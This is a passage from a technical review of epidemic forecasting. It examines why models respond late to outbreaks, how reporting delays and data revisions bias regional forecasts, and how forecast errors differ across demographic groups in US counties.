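
The test was also hard for the networks in two ways. For daily data, 100 observations cover little more than three months, so a network might have to forecast a new wave without having trained on an earlier one. Pooling many regions doesn't help much if all of them had few cases in those months. In three of the daily datasets, each value is an average of the last seven days and shares six of those days with the next value, so persistence is very hard to beat one day ahead.

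### Adding epidemic knowledge

The benchmark team then tried to improve the networks by adding four kinds of "epidemic priors", which build in knowledge about epidemics or their data.

| Prior | How it works | Typical size of the gains, where it helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar | Adds a learned correction for the day of the week or the week of the year | Sometimes more than 20% lower RMSE |
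| Filter | Leaves zeros and outliers out of the training loss | Sometimes more than 20% lower RMSE |
| Epidemic equations | Trains a second branch that forecasts with equations for how infection spreads, and adds that branch's error to the loss | Often 5–15% lower RMSE |
| Epidemic-informed network | Learns a hidden epidemic curve from time alone and ties the main network's forecasts to it | Often 5–15% lower RMSE |

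No prior worked everywhere, and adding one to a network more often made its forecasts worse than better. The team therefore searched for the best combination of priors for each method and dataset. This test is optimistic because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance. It lowered RMSE by an average of 9% and raised win rates by 15%. Some methods then beat persistence, but most still did not, and the networks with the map did not beat the methods without it. Choosing the priors specifically for outbreaks led to the same conclusion.

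The filter could contribute to under-forecasting because it drops training values that are unusually high for the series, including real peaks as well as reporting errors. Between 2% and 10% of the values in each dataset were high outliers, and the shares were similar during outbreaks. A network that never trains on the highest counts is less likely to forecast them. The signed errors come from each method's best combination of priors, so the filter may explain some of the shortfall.

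Reporting problems also explain part of the networks' poor accuracy. With zeros and outliers excluded from the evaluation, many methods improved by 10–25% relative to persistence. On US case counts, the best versions then beat persistence at nearly every horizon, but this didn't happen in every dataset.

### Whether neighboring regions help

Graph networks are supposed to respond earlier because a rise in one state can help predict a rise in a neighboring state. The results above suggest that a map of shared borders helps little with this, but the problem could also be the networks that used the map. To check this, the benchmark team searched for a better network with TusoAI, an automated system that uses a language model to rewrite a forecasting program repeatedly and keeps the changes that improve the program's accuracy.

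The team gave it a simple graph network and told it to use the map. The search ran for 24 hours on the influenza data alone and tried more than 250 ways to use shared borders. The resulting model beat persistence on 6 of the 11 datasets. On four of these, the best original graph network had not beaten the methods without a map. But accuracy often improved when the team removed everything in the new model that used the map, so the gains had come from better handling of time.

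This is good evidence against using shared borders as an input, though it comes from one search on one disease. Other regions' data may still help, because people fly and commute between places that don't share a border, and the benchmark did not test travel data. A study of Ebola, described below, compared two non-neural models that differed only in how they linked areas. A "gravity" model, in which the link between two areas grows with both populations and shrinks with distance, generally did better than one that linked only adjacent areas.

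*SpatialEpiBench* scored only point forecasts, because most of the networks produce nothing else, so it can't show whether the outbreaks fell inside reasonable prediction intervals. It also covers mostly influenza and COVID-19. Panja and colleagues found that series for mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue and Zika have more sudden spikes than series for influenza, so a late response would probably cause larger errors for those diseases.

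### The same pattern in Australia without neural networks

Models other than deep learning also respond late to outbreaks. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 forecasts that their consortium produced for the Australian government between July 2020 and December 2022. The forecasts gave daily cases in each of the eight states and territories for the next 28 days. Each forecast combined up to four models, with equal weight for each team, and none was a neural network. Two were compartmental models, which divide the population into groups such as susceptible and infectious. The third simulated chains of infection, and the fourth was an autoregressive model trained on case counts from around the world.

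Moss and colleagues calculated bias scores for forecasts made within four weeks of the largest peaks. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, while those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high. Over the whole period, forecasts were usually too low at the beginning and end of a wave and too high around its peak. The trend forecast in the constructed example followed the same sequence.

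Hindsight also accounts for some of this, since cases always rise before an observed peak and fall after it. Government action may account for some of the over-forecasts. The models assumed that policies would stay the same, but a forecast of rapid growth could lead to restrictions that prevented that growth.

The forecasts were worst during the first Omicron wave in early 2022. They were too low, then too high, and put the peaks about two weeks too late. Vaccines protected less well against Omicron than the compartmental models assumed, and the share of infections that testing detected was changing fast. Two teams tried to correct their forecasts by changing the assumptions about immunity and detection. When they refitted the models to the reported cases, other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecasts hardly changed. Different assumptions could fit the same rising curve, and all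 of them implied continued growth.

Forecasts based on cases up to May 31, 2022 predicted a decline in every state and territory, in line with the recent trend. On June 16 the consortium received genetic data from New South Wales showing how much faster the BA.5 variant was spreading than its predecessors. The teams added this advantage to the compartmental models, and the next forecasts predicted a rise everywhere, although reported cases were not yet rising. Cases started to rise later that month and peaked in July. Any model would have had trouble predicting this rise from case counts alone.

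### The US case forecasts that the CDC stopped publishing

The largest evaluation of forecasts by epidemic phase has similar results. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) covers about 9.7 million forecasts from the US hub, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. About 9.4 million were for counties and 280,132 for states and territories, although the abstract calls them state-level forecasts. The models included compartmental, statistical and machine learning approaches.

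Case forecasts were generally poor. Only 7 of 22 teams had a better weighted interval score than the persistence baseline at the state level. The prediction intervals were also too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of the observations at the state, county or national level.

Lopez and colleagues assigned each week in each state to one of four phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person was infecting. Teams generally forecast too few cases in the increasing phase and too many in the decreasing phase. At the peak, most forecasts were still too low, although several were too high. These errors are more like those of the persistence forecast in the constructed example than those of the trend forecast. Lopez and colleagues also classified the forecasts as increasing, decreasing, or "stable or uncertain", and most often they were stable or uncertain. Forecasts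 of an increase were more common for peak weeks than for weeks in the increasing phase, which also suggests that the models responded late to growth.

Coverage of the 95% intervals changed with the phase in the same way. It was highest when cases were at a low point and fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the hub ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained fewer than half of the state observations. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after these repeated failures during surges. In the last set it posted, the reported counts were outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

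Low coverage in a growth phase can result from intervals that are too narrow, forecasts that are too low, or both. The persistence baseline's median forecast is always no change, yet it outperformed most teams in the increasing and decreasing phases because its intervals were wider. Wider intervals would have better reflected the uncertainty in the teams' forecasts, but the medians would still have been too low as the waves grew.

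Forecasts of deaths performed better than forecasts of cases. Lopez and colleagues note that teams generally used reported cases, which rise before deaths, to forecast deaths. Forecasters had no equally clear early signal for cases. Together with the BA.5 episode in Australia, this suggests that missing information is a major cause of late response, whichever kind of model a forecaster uses.

### Experts and models in an Ebola epidemic

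People who know an outbreak well can also anchor on recent events. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' forecasts with those of two models in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Between November 2019 and March 2020, the researchers conducted 40 interviews with 15 experts, most of whom worked for the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The experts estimated the probability that each local health zone would report at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the following month.

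The researchers measured bias by adding up a forecaster's probabilities and subtracting the number of zones that reached the threshold. For example, a forecaster who gives ten zones a 30% chance each expects three to reach it. If only one does, the forecaster's bias is +2.

The experts overestimated how many zones would have at least 2 cases and underestimated how many would have at least 20. Twelve of the 15 experts showed this pattern. In January the experts gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, but it reported 22. In February, after Mabalako had reported cases for two months, they gave it a 60% chance of at least six cases, but it had none.

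The two models, which projected recent cases forward within and between zones, had no consistent bias in either direction. Overall, they were about as accurate as the experts' combined forecast. The models did better at the lowest threshold, but in March, when the epidemic had stopped in these zones, they did much worse than the experts.

This study is a small exception to the pattern in the others, because simple models that relied on past cases had no clear directional bias. But it covered only the end of the epidemic, when few zones reached the higher thresholds, so it provides little evidence of how the models or the experts would have done while cases were accelerating.

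### A network whose forecasts were too high during growth

Models can also err in the opposite direction during growth. Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested a network trained to reproduce the equations of a compartmental model. The training loss of a physics-informed network includes a penalty for violating such equations. They trained the network once, over a range of possible transmission rates and reporting delays. Each week, they estimated these values from the data so far and projected the epidemic up to four weeks ahead. They compared the network with a conventional simulation model based on the same equations.

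The network and the simulation were both used to forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in London's first wave, from February to July 2020. Apart from the first forecasts, both models predicted far too many deaths during the growth phase and around the peak. Forecasts made one week ahead were about twice the recorded deaths, and those made three and four weeks ahead were four to seven times the recorded deaths. The network's mean absolute error was 2.5 times that of a simple baseline, and the simulation's was 3.6 times that of the baseline.

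Neither model included lockdowns or changes in behavior. With a fixed transmission rate, both projected an epidemic that would slow mainly as people became immune, but the real one slowed much sooner. Deaths were still rising, but their growth was already slowing, and a forecast that extends earlier growth is then too high. The London result is therefore consistent with the late-response explanation, but it shows that "growth phase" is too broad a category, because the error can change sign before the peak.

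The same study shows that overconfidence can occur without a clear directional bias. In two simulated epidemics, the network's 90% intervals contained only 55% and 32% of the observations, while the simulation's intervals contained all of them. As growth accelerated, the medians of both models alternated between too high and too low. The network's intervals were narrow because they included uncertainty about the parameters but not the randomness of transmission. Adding that randomness would correct the simulated forecasts but not the London forecasts, in which the whole distribution was in the wrong place.

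### Pretrained models and calibration

Pretrained time-series models are trained on thousands of series, so they might be less prone to overconfidence than networks trained on one short epidemic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared five of them, including Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a conventional deep network. The six datasets covered product reviews, shopping, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents.

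Adler and colleagues used two measures of calibration. The first compares one-sided coverage with the stated level at nine quantiles and averages the absolute differences. The pretrained models' average difference was generally around 5 percentage points or less, except on the patent data, and was lower than that of ARIMA and N-BEATS. The second compares the coverage of central intervals with their stated level. By this measure, the pretrained models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, except on the patent data, where every model was overconfident.

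Models were overconfident in long forecasts when they had to feed their own predictions back in as inputs. Each round treats uncertain predictions as data, so some of the uncertainty disappears. Models that could produce the whole forecast in one pass mostly avoided this problem. Weekly epidemic forecasts are short enough for a single pass, so the problem matters more for daily forecasts over several months.

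Neither measure can show whether a model responds late to outbreaks. The central-interval measure doesn't distinguish observations above the interval from those below it, and the quantile measure drops the sign of each difference. Both also average over time, so opposite errors in a wave's rise and decline can cancel. Conditions change at the start of a wave, but Adler and colleagues left the effect of such changes for future work and did not include epidemics.

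### Where networks did better

Neural networks have done better in other comparisons, as Chronos-2 did for respiratory illness in Europe and DeepCOVID did for the first wave of US deaths. In the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues, Microsoft's deep learning model, DeepSTIA, was one of six models that beat persistence at both the state and national levels.

LNQ-ens1 performed best in that evaluation. It combined three machine learning models, using weights that its developers adjusted by hand each week. It beat the baseline in all four epidemic phases, and its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes in each. This is the strongest evidence that machine learning forecasts can remain reliable while cases are rising. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, and its short description of the method doesn't show which component, dataset or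 adjustment accounted for the model's performance.

These successes are compatible with the failures in *SpatialEpiBench* because the networks had different data. Chronos-2 had trained on a huge collection of other series, and DeepCOVID and LNQ-ens1 used data beyond past values of the target, whereas the benchmark's networks had 100 recent observations and a map. The successes were also in accuracy, which does not indicate whether the remaining errors were over- or under-forecasts.

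A more direct test would be to train the same network with and without an early signal, such as wastewater or variant data, and compare the signed errors on dates when growth had just begun. If the network under-forecast by as much with the signal as without it, its training or design would be a more likely cause than missing information.

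## Uneven reporting and revised data as sources of regional bias

The errors discussed so far are differences between forecasts and reported counts. These counts depend on how many people get infected, how many get tested, and how quickly the results reach the health department. Regions differ in all of these, so a forecast can match the reports everywhere and still mislead readers about where the disease is worst. It can also look biased when only the reporting has changed.

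### Bias against reports and bias against the true burden

Ascertainment is the share of true infections or deaths that a surveillance system records. In a hypothetical example, two regions, North and South, each have 1,000 infections a week. North records 50% of them and South records 20%. A model forecasts both reported counts exactly. South then expands its testing and records 30%.

| | North | South | South after more testing |
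| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True infections | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported cases | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Forecast | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Error against reports | 0 | 0 | −100 (−33%) |
| Error against infections | −500 (−50%) | −800 (−80%) | −800 (−80%) |

At first, the forecasts are unbiased when compared with the reports, but they make South look less than half as badly hit as North. After the change in testing, the forecast for South is a third too low. An evaluator could easily mistake this error for a late response to an outbreak, even though infections never rose.

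Reported cases equal infections times ascertainment, so on the log scale

error against infections = error against reports + ln(ascertainment)

For South after the change, this is −0.41 − 1.20 = −1.61. The growth rate of reports is likewise the sum of the growth rates of infections and ascertainment. When ascertainment is low but constant, reports still grow at the same rate as infections, and a network trained only on reports cannot detect the missing infections. A change in ascertainment makes the growth rate wrong as well. For example, when a region runs out of tests during a wave, its reports level off while infections keep rising, and a forecast that matches the reports falls further below the true number of infections as the wave grows.

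Measuring bias against the true burden therefore requires a separate estimate of infections. Widanagamaachchi, Callahan and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Veteran COVID‐19 Cases Were There during the Pandemic?*, made one for about 9 million people enrolled in the US Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. They estimated how many more veterans died than expected, treated the excess as COVID-19 deaths, and used fatality rates by age and wave to calculate the number of symptomatic cases. VA records contained 761,132 cases up to the spring of 2023. The estimate was 6.39 million symptomatic cases, 8.4 times as many, which implies that the records captured about 12% of them.

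The ratio is very uncertain. Other assumptions gave ratios from 5.5 to 16.8, and two of the totals exceeded the number of veterans, although the method is meant to count only first infections. VA records also miss many veterans who got tested elsewhere, so public case counts were probably more complete. Even at the lowest ratio, the records would have missed about four in five cases.

The ratio of estimated to documented cases also changed over time and differed by race. The study has no regional breakdown, so it is only indirect evidence of regional differences, based on how populations vary between regions. Widanagamaachchi and colleagues point out that most forecasts trained on such data predict future documented cases rather than future infections.

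### How late reports create a false decline

Recent counts are usually incomplete because some reports arrive late. Health departments add these reports over the following weeks, a process called data revision or backfill. Suppose two hypothetical regions both have exactly 100 admissions every week, but one reports faster than the other. These are the counts available at the end of week 4, with a simple trend forecast for week 5:

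| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Forecast for week 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast reporting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Slow reporting | 100 | 95 | 85 | 60 | 42 |

The forecast is 10 too low in one region and 58 too low in the other, although their epidemics are identical. A network can produce the same error if it trains on final counts and then forecasts from provisional ones, because its training data contained no incomplete weeks.

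A network trained on archived data, with each count as it stood on the forecast date, can learn that the latest count is usually too low. But a pooled model may learn only the average shortfall. In the example, the week 4 counts are 95% and 60% complete, an average of 77.5%. Dividing both counts by 0.775 gives 123 for the fast region and 77 for the slow one. This removes the overall bias but leaves the forecasts too high in the fast region and too low in the slow one. To correct both, the model needs the region or the region's past revisions as an input.

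### How much revisions differ between places

In *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured these differences for 46 countries and territories in the Americas. The region's public dengue database overwrites old counts, so they saved copies of it over two seasons. They calculated completeness, the share of the final count that had been reported after a given delay. If 90 of an eventual 100 cases have been reported after one week, completeness is 90%, and dividing the provisional count by 0.9 gives the final count.

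About 91% of the countries had reporting delays, and counts took an average of 13.9 weeks to settle, with the middle half of countries ranging from 3 to 17 weeks. Holidays added delays at different times of year, such as July in Cuba, November in Suriname and around Christmas in Costa Rica. A few countries first reported too many cases, perhaps because laboratory tests later ruled some out. Uncorrected counts would push forecasts up in those countries and down in most others.

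Delays also grew with the severity of an outbreak, more than with its size. This makes a fixed correction unreliable in severe outbreaks, when it is most needed. If a region's first reports normally include 60% of admissions but only 50% in a severe outbreak, 200 admissions first appear as 100. Dividing by 0.6 gives 167, which is still 17% too low.

The main deep learning study of revisions is *Back2Future* by Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021). They collected weekly versions of COVID-19 deaths and 20 other signals, including tests, hospital data and phone mobility, for the 50 US states. They counted a value as settled once it stayed within 5% of its final level. On average, this took 1.55 weeks in Georgia and 3.83 weeks in Texas. Death counts took about three weeks to settle, and the first reported counts differed from the final ones by about 5% on average.

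Some of the other revisions in the study look enormous, with first values in half the states differing from final ones by an average of 280% or more. Differences this large must come from first values that were far too high, or from signals such as mobility, which record changes from a baseline and can have a final value close to zero. Missing reports alone can't explain them, because they can make a count at most 100% too low.

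Revisions affect evaluation as well as forecasting. When Kamarthi and colleagues scored leading models against the first reported deaths, the mean absolute error was on average 9.6 lower than when they used the settled counts. An evaluator who scores every state after one week will therefore tend to overrate the models, by amounts that vary by state.

### Networks that model revisions

The Back2Future network adjusts another model's finished forecasts. It represents each signal in each state as a node in a graph and links nodes with similar revision histories. A recurrent network with message passing encodes these histories, and another recurrent network encodes the original model's past forecasts along with the first and revised counts that followed. Back2Future then outputs a correction c between −1 and 1 and multiplies the original forecast by (1 + c).

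In tests on state deaths from January to June 2021, Back2Future lowered the mean absolute error of two-week-ahead forecasts for all five models it adjusted. The reduction was 5% for the US hub's ensemble and 10% for DeepCOVID. Two simpler networks that corrected forecasts without revision data raised the error of all five, which suggests that the revision histories helped.

States with slower reporting did not consistently gain more. The ensemble improved by more than 15% in Texas, where data took longest to reach their final values, but Georgia, where they did so fastest, was among the five states with the largest average gains across models. The comparison used absolute errors, so it can't show whether the correction removed a bias.

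Other networks estimate the final counts directly. *Fast and Trustworthy Nowcasting of Dengue Fever* describes one for São Paulo whose loss was nearly 30% lower than the next best method's. It needed two to four years of data to outperform the alternatives, and places that overwrite their old counts would have to start an archive first. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (Guan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines neural networks with a compartmental model. When correcting provisional COVID-19 case counts, the combined model had a root mean squared error about 20% lower than an LSTM's in Bogotá and 82% lower for the United States. It also used sensitive data (card transactions in Bogotá and hospital data in the US), so revision modeling may account for only part of the gain.

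Susong and colleagues tested what information could help predict the final count from the provisional one. The country itself was the best predictor, but a combination of its disaster-risk rating, travel time to health care, and the fatality rate and severity of its outbreak did almost as well. That combination could therefore provide a first estimate of the correction for countries without archived data.

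### When a test uses data that forecasters did not have

A model tested on past dates can gain an unfair advantage if it receives the revised counts. The model in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* had this advantage over the COVID-19 hub ensemble, whose members had made their forecasts from provisional data. The model's mean WIS was 11% lower than the ensemble's in the 2024–25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the same forecasts by how much the last available count later changed.

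| Later revision of the last count | Model's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
| --- | --- |
| 0–1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

The model had no advantage where the count barely changed and a 31% advantage where it changed most. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions by number of admissions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference.

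Bracher and Funk conclude that leaked information explains virtually all of the improvement. The table supports this less clearly for moderate revisions, since the model was still 6% better across all state-weeks with revisions of 10% or less. Revisions to earlier weeks could explain this 6% advantage, but the analysis grouped forecasts only by revisions to the last count. The advantage was just 2% when that count was revised by up to 10 admissions in either direction.

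A map of such a comparison would make the ensemble look especially poor in states with unreliable first reports, even if it used the available data well. The AI system did not depend on the leak to perform well. A substantially revised version forecast in real time during the 2025–26 season and ranked first for all three diseases in the comparison.

### Gaps in phone and survey data

Many networks also use mobility data, which cover only people whose phones share their location. These data can under-represent older and Black residents, and the share of people missing varies by county. Cai (2025), in *Amplification of Demographic Bias in Epidemiological Forecasting*, notes a similar problem with smartphone symptom trackers, whose users tend to be younger and wealthier than the general population.

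The direction of the error depends on how the people missing from the data behave. In a hypothetical county, 30% of residents are over 65 and cut their travel by half, while everyone else cuts theirs by 10%. The true average reduction is 22%, but if only 10% of the phones in the data belong to older residents, the measured reduction is 14%. A network could then overestimate contact between people and forecast too many cases. It could forecast too few if the data missed people who had to keep traveling to work. Black and Hispanic Americans held a disproportionate share of front-line jobs during the pandemic, so data that under-represent them could make a county seem to have reduced its travel more than it had.

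A network trained separately on each county may learn to compensate for a constant gap, because it learns how that county's phone data relate to its cases. A pooled model without a county identifier can't do this. Neither kind of model can easily handle a sudden change in who is in the sample.

### A test of whether models amplify under-reporting

In an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Cai tested whether forecasting models make demographic under-reporting worse, using daily COVID-19 cases from Georgia's 159 counties. Cai treated the original counts as the truth and created artificially low "reported" counts by removing cases in proportion to each county's share of residents aged 65 and over. Cai then divided the counties into two groups, averaging 16.5% and 25.7% older residents.

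Cai trained three models on the reduced counts: ARIMA, the graph network ColaGNN, and SIR-NN, a physics-informed network based on a simple compartmental model. These are their average errors against the original counts over seven days:

| Model | Absolute error, fewer older residents | Absolute error, more older residents | Relative error, fewer older residents | Relative error, more older residents |
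| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA | 11.16 | 9.79 | 51.75 | 71.94 |
| ColaGNN | 8.66 | 8.37 | 90.19 | 77.91 |
| SIR-NN | 29.83 | 29.12 | 1,741 | 1,767 |

ARIMA's relative error was 39% higher in the counties with more under-reporting, while SIR-NN's was about the same in both groups and ColaGNN's was lower in the counties with more under-reporting. All three models had slightly higher absolute error in the counties with less under-reporting. The thesis's abstract says that relative error consistently rose with under-reporting, but the ColaGNN results contradict this.

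Even ARIMA's gap is weak evidence of amplification. The artificial under-reporting removed an average of only 0.40 cases a day in one group and 0.35 in the other, far less than any model's error. ARIMA's relative errors also barely changed when Cai measured them against the reduced counts (51.76 and 71.96). The gap more likely arose because the counties with more older residents had fewer cases (3.57 a day compared with 20.56), which tends to increase relative errors. The thesis reports no control in which the same models were trained on the original counts.

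The thesis also used a 30-day simulation of 27 areas in Fulton County, Georgia, to test only ARIMA and ColaGNN. Both models had larger absolute errors in areas with more older people (3.32 compared with 2.35 for ARIMA, and 6.03 compared with 4.90 for ColaGNN). ARIMA's relative error was also slightly higher in these areas, at 0.090 compared with 0.083. ColaGNN's relative error can't be interpreted because one table gives 0.30 for areas with more older people and 0.50 for the others, while another table reverses these values.

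None of these measures distinguishes over-forecasting from under-forecasting. According to the thesis, though, ColaGNN's Georgia forecasts were too low against the original counts and slightly too high against the reduced ones. Since the two sets of counts differed by at most 0.40 cases a day on average, the average under-forecast must have been smaller than that.

### Correcting case counts before training

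One remedy for under-reporting is to train models on estimates of the true number of cases. Smolyak, Abrar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Case Correction Methods*, tested how this affects forecasts for US counties in 2020. They used linear quantile regression on the previous three days' counts, not a neural network. For each group of counties, they divided the average pinball loss by that of majority-White counties. A ratio of 1 means the two groups had equal error, but the ratio doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

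One correction method estimates the trend in infections from both cases and deaths. Across 1,933 counties, it generally brought errors for majority-Black counties closer to those for majority-White counties, which had been higher. In forecasts one and two weeks ahead, errors for majority-Hispanic counties did not differ significantly from those for majority-White counties before the correction, but they did afterward.

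The change of scale may explain part of this result. Smolyak and colleagues measured errors per head for the original cases but used a logarithmic trend for the corrected ones. A change of scale alone can change which places have the largest errors, as the earlier comparison of error scales showed.

The other method divides later deaths by an age-adjusted fatality rate from South Korea, where testing was widespread. In a test on 515 counties from April to June 2020, it widened the gap for majority-Black counties and for counties where no group had a majority. For the counties with no majority, a significant difference appeared in forecasts two weeks ahead (p = 0.028), but this is weak evidence by itself because the study made dozens of such comparisons. The gap narrowed for majority-Hispanic counties in forecasts one and two weeks ahead, but there were only 13 of these counties.

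Both tests scored the corrected forecasts against corrected counts, so they can't show whether the forecasts came closer to the true number of infections. The death-based method could itself introduce regional bias, because it assumes that infected people of the same age are equally likely to die everywhere. If the assumed fatality rate is 1%, ten deaths imply 1,000 infections. But in a county where poor access to care raises the true rate to 2%, ten deaths correspond to only 500 infections. A model trained on the corrected counts would learn to forecast twice as many infections there as occur.

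## Whether forecast errors fall unequally on population groups

The main concern is whether forecasts work equally well for Black and White residents. Researchers cannot check this directly for COVID-19 in the United States, because health departments did not collect complete county case counts by race. They instead use counties as stand-ins for the groups that live in them and compare errors across different kinds of county. Smolyak and colleagues, for example, compared majority-Black counties with majority-White ones.

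### What a county label leaves out

The simplest method labels each county with its largest racial or ethnic group. A county that is 48% White and 45% Black then gets the same label as one that is 98% White. If most members of a group live in counties where another group is largest, the forecasts for those counties count toward the other group's average.

A regression of county errors on population shares distinguishes a county where a group makes up 48% of residents from one where it makes up 98%. But neither method shows how cases changed within a county. If cases surge in Hispanic neighborhoods and fall elsewhere, the forecast for the whole county may still be exactly right. So if errors rise with a county's Hispanic share, that is evidence about counties, and concluding that errors are larger for Hispanic residents would be an ecological fallacy.

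### Error parity and its tests

Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, define error parity precisely. For groups A and B and any value x,

P(error ≤ x | group A) = P(error ≤ x | group B)

This is stricter than equal averages, because the spread and the tails must match too. Their test has two stages:

1. An Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions and is sensitive to their tails, checks whether the groups' errors could have come from one distribution.
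2. If it rejects that, a permutation test looks for the difference. It shuffles the group labels thousands of times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones in mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (heaviness of the tails).

The evaluator chooses which kind of error to test. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend using signed errors in most cases, because over- and under-forecasts have different consequences.

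Other studies use the kind of error ratio that Smolyak and colleagues calculated, a group's average pinball loss divided by that of White-majority counties. This ratio compares only the size of the errors. In a constructed example, a model forecasts 100 cases in each of two counties, which then record 150 and 50. The pinball loss of the median is 25 in both, so the ratio is 1, although one forecast was 50 too low and the other 50 too high. Using more quantiles doesn't reveal this difference if the forecast intervals are symmetric, but a test on signed errors would.

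### Signed errors in 2021

Gursoy and Kakadiaris applied their test to weekly county case forecasts from the US hub for 2021. They labeled 2,494 counties "White" because their non-Hispanic White share exceeded the national figure of slightly under 60%, and labeled the other 648 "Non-White". They dropped county-weeks with fewer than 100 new cases and kept the hub's ensemble and four models with nearly complete records. They expressed errors as percentages of recorded cases.

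| Model | Mean error, White | Mean error, Non-White | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | 0% | +6% | 59% | 112% |
| University of Virginia | 0% | +3% | 55% | 66% |
| Hub ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% |

All five models failed the parity test. Mean errors were significantly lower in White-labeled counties for every model, and errors varied significantly more in the other counties for every model except Virginia's. For the ensemble, the gap in mean error was 4 percentage points, which is small compared with a standard deviation of over 30. The gap for Facebook's model was 14 points, which is large enough to matter to a planner.

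The statistical significance is probably overstated because the permutation test shuffles labels among county-weeks as if they were independent, even though neighboring counties and successive weeks share the same waves.

Two choices in the method, the 100-case cutoff and the percentage scale, could also have created part of the gap, although Gursoy and Kakadiaris did not test this. Under the cutoff, a small county that normally records 80 cases a week enters the data only in unexpectedly bad weeks, when even an ideal forecast would look too low. White-labeled counties are probably smaller on average, so the cutoff would affect them more. The percentage scale is asymmetric, so the greater scatter in the Non-White counties raises their mean error. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also note that many forecasts of zero contributed to the low average in White-labeled counties. They present the case study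 as a demonstration of the test and not as conclusive evidence.

### The audit of the US hub's case forecasts

*Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It covers forecasts from 36 models, including deep learning, compartmental and statistical ones, for 3,067 counties one to four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to October 2022. For each forecast, the researchers averaged the pinball loss over seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They then removed the top 1% of values, took the square root of the remaining values, and regressed the logarithm of the expected result on the county's Black, Hispanic and Asian population shares.

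The regression controlled for the state, the share of residents aged 65 and over, some health conditions, the phase of the pandemic, the forecast horizon, the type of model and whether it used mobility data. A second regression replaced the population shares with three levels of urbanization. The audit left out Native American and Pacific Islander populations because their shares are below 1% in most counties.

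Abrar and colleagues describe their main result as a 21.6% increase in error for every one-percentage-point increase in a county's Hispanic share. This can't be right, because a county whose Hispanic share is 20 points higher would have errors 50 times as large. The regression probably coded shares from 0 to 1, in which case 21.6% is the estimated difference in error between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely White one. The table uses this interpretation, and its last column squares the published ratios to give a rough comparison on the scale of the loss.

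| Comparison | Ratio of the square root of the loss | Approximate ratio of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Hispanic, compared with all White | 1.216 | 1.48 |
| All Black, compared with all White | 0.976 | 0.95 |
| All Asian, compared with all White | 0.515 | 0.27 |
| Small-town or rural, compared with large metropolitan | 1.065 | 1.13 |
| Small or medium metropolitan, compared with large metropolitan | 1.027 | 1.05 |
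| Four weeks ahead, compared with one | 1.300 | 1.69 |

The differences between real counties are much smaller than those in the first three rows. A county with ten percentage points more Hispanic residents would have a loss about 4% higher. The Asian estimate is an extrapolation, since the average county is only 1.5% Asian. The urbanization rows compare actual categories, and the gaps between them are modest compared with the effect of forecasting four weeks ahead instead of one.

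Every race and urbanization estimate in the table has a p-value below 0.001, but these p-values are not very informative because the regression treats 1.5 million observations as independent, although dozens of models forecast the same county for the same week. With a sample that large, even a 2.4% difference has a very small p-value.

The gaps also changed over the pandemic. Abrar and colleagues divided the period into seven phases by the peaks and valleys in national cases. These are the differences in the square root of the loss, compared with White populations in the first two columns and large metropolitan counties in the third:

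| Phase | Hispanic | Black | Small-town or rural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +101.8% | +113.0% | +11.6% |
| 1 | +36.6% | −6.7% | +11.3% |
| 2 | +10.8% | −16.3% | −4.2% |
| 3 | +15.6% | +15.2% | +12.4% |
| 4 | −8.2% | −42.5% | +2.1% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −20.1% | −8.5% |
| 6 | +12.0% | +12.7% | +12.0% |

The overall figure for Black populations is close to zero, but it averages one phase in which errors were more than twice as large and another in which they were over 40% smaller. The estimates for Asian populations ranged from −88.9% to +387.1%, probably because the data contain little information about counties with large Asian populations.

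Gaps were generally smaller at longer horizons. The Hispanic gap fell from 29.8% one week ahead to 16.8% four weeks ahead, and the gap for small-town and rural counties fell from 13.3% to 2.0%. Abrar and colleagues suggest that flaws in local data matter less at longer horizons because forecasting several weeks ahead is difficult everywhere.

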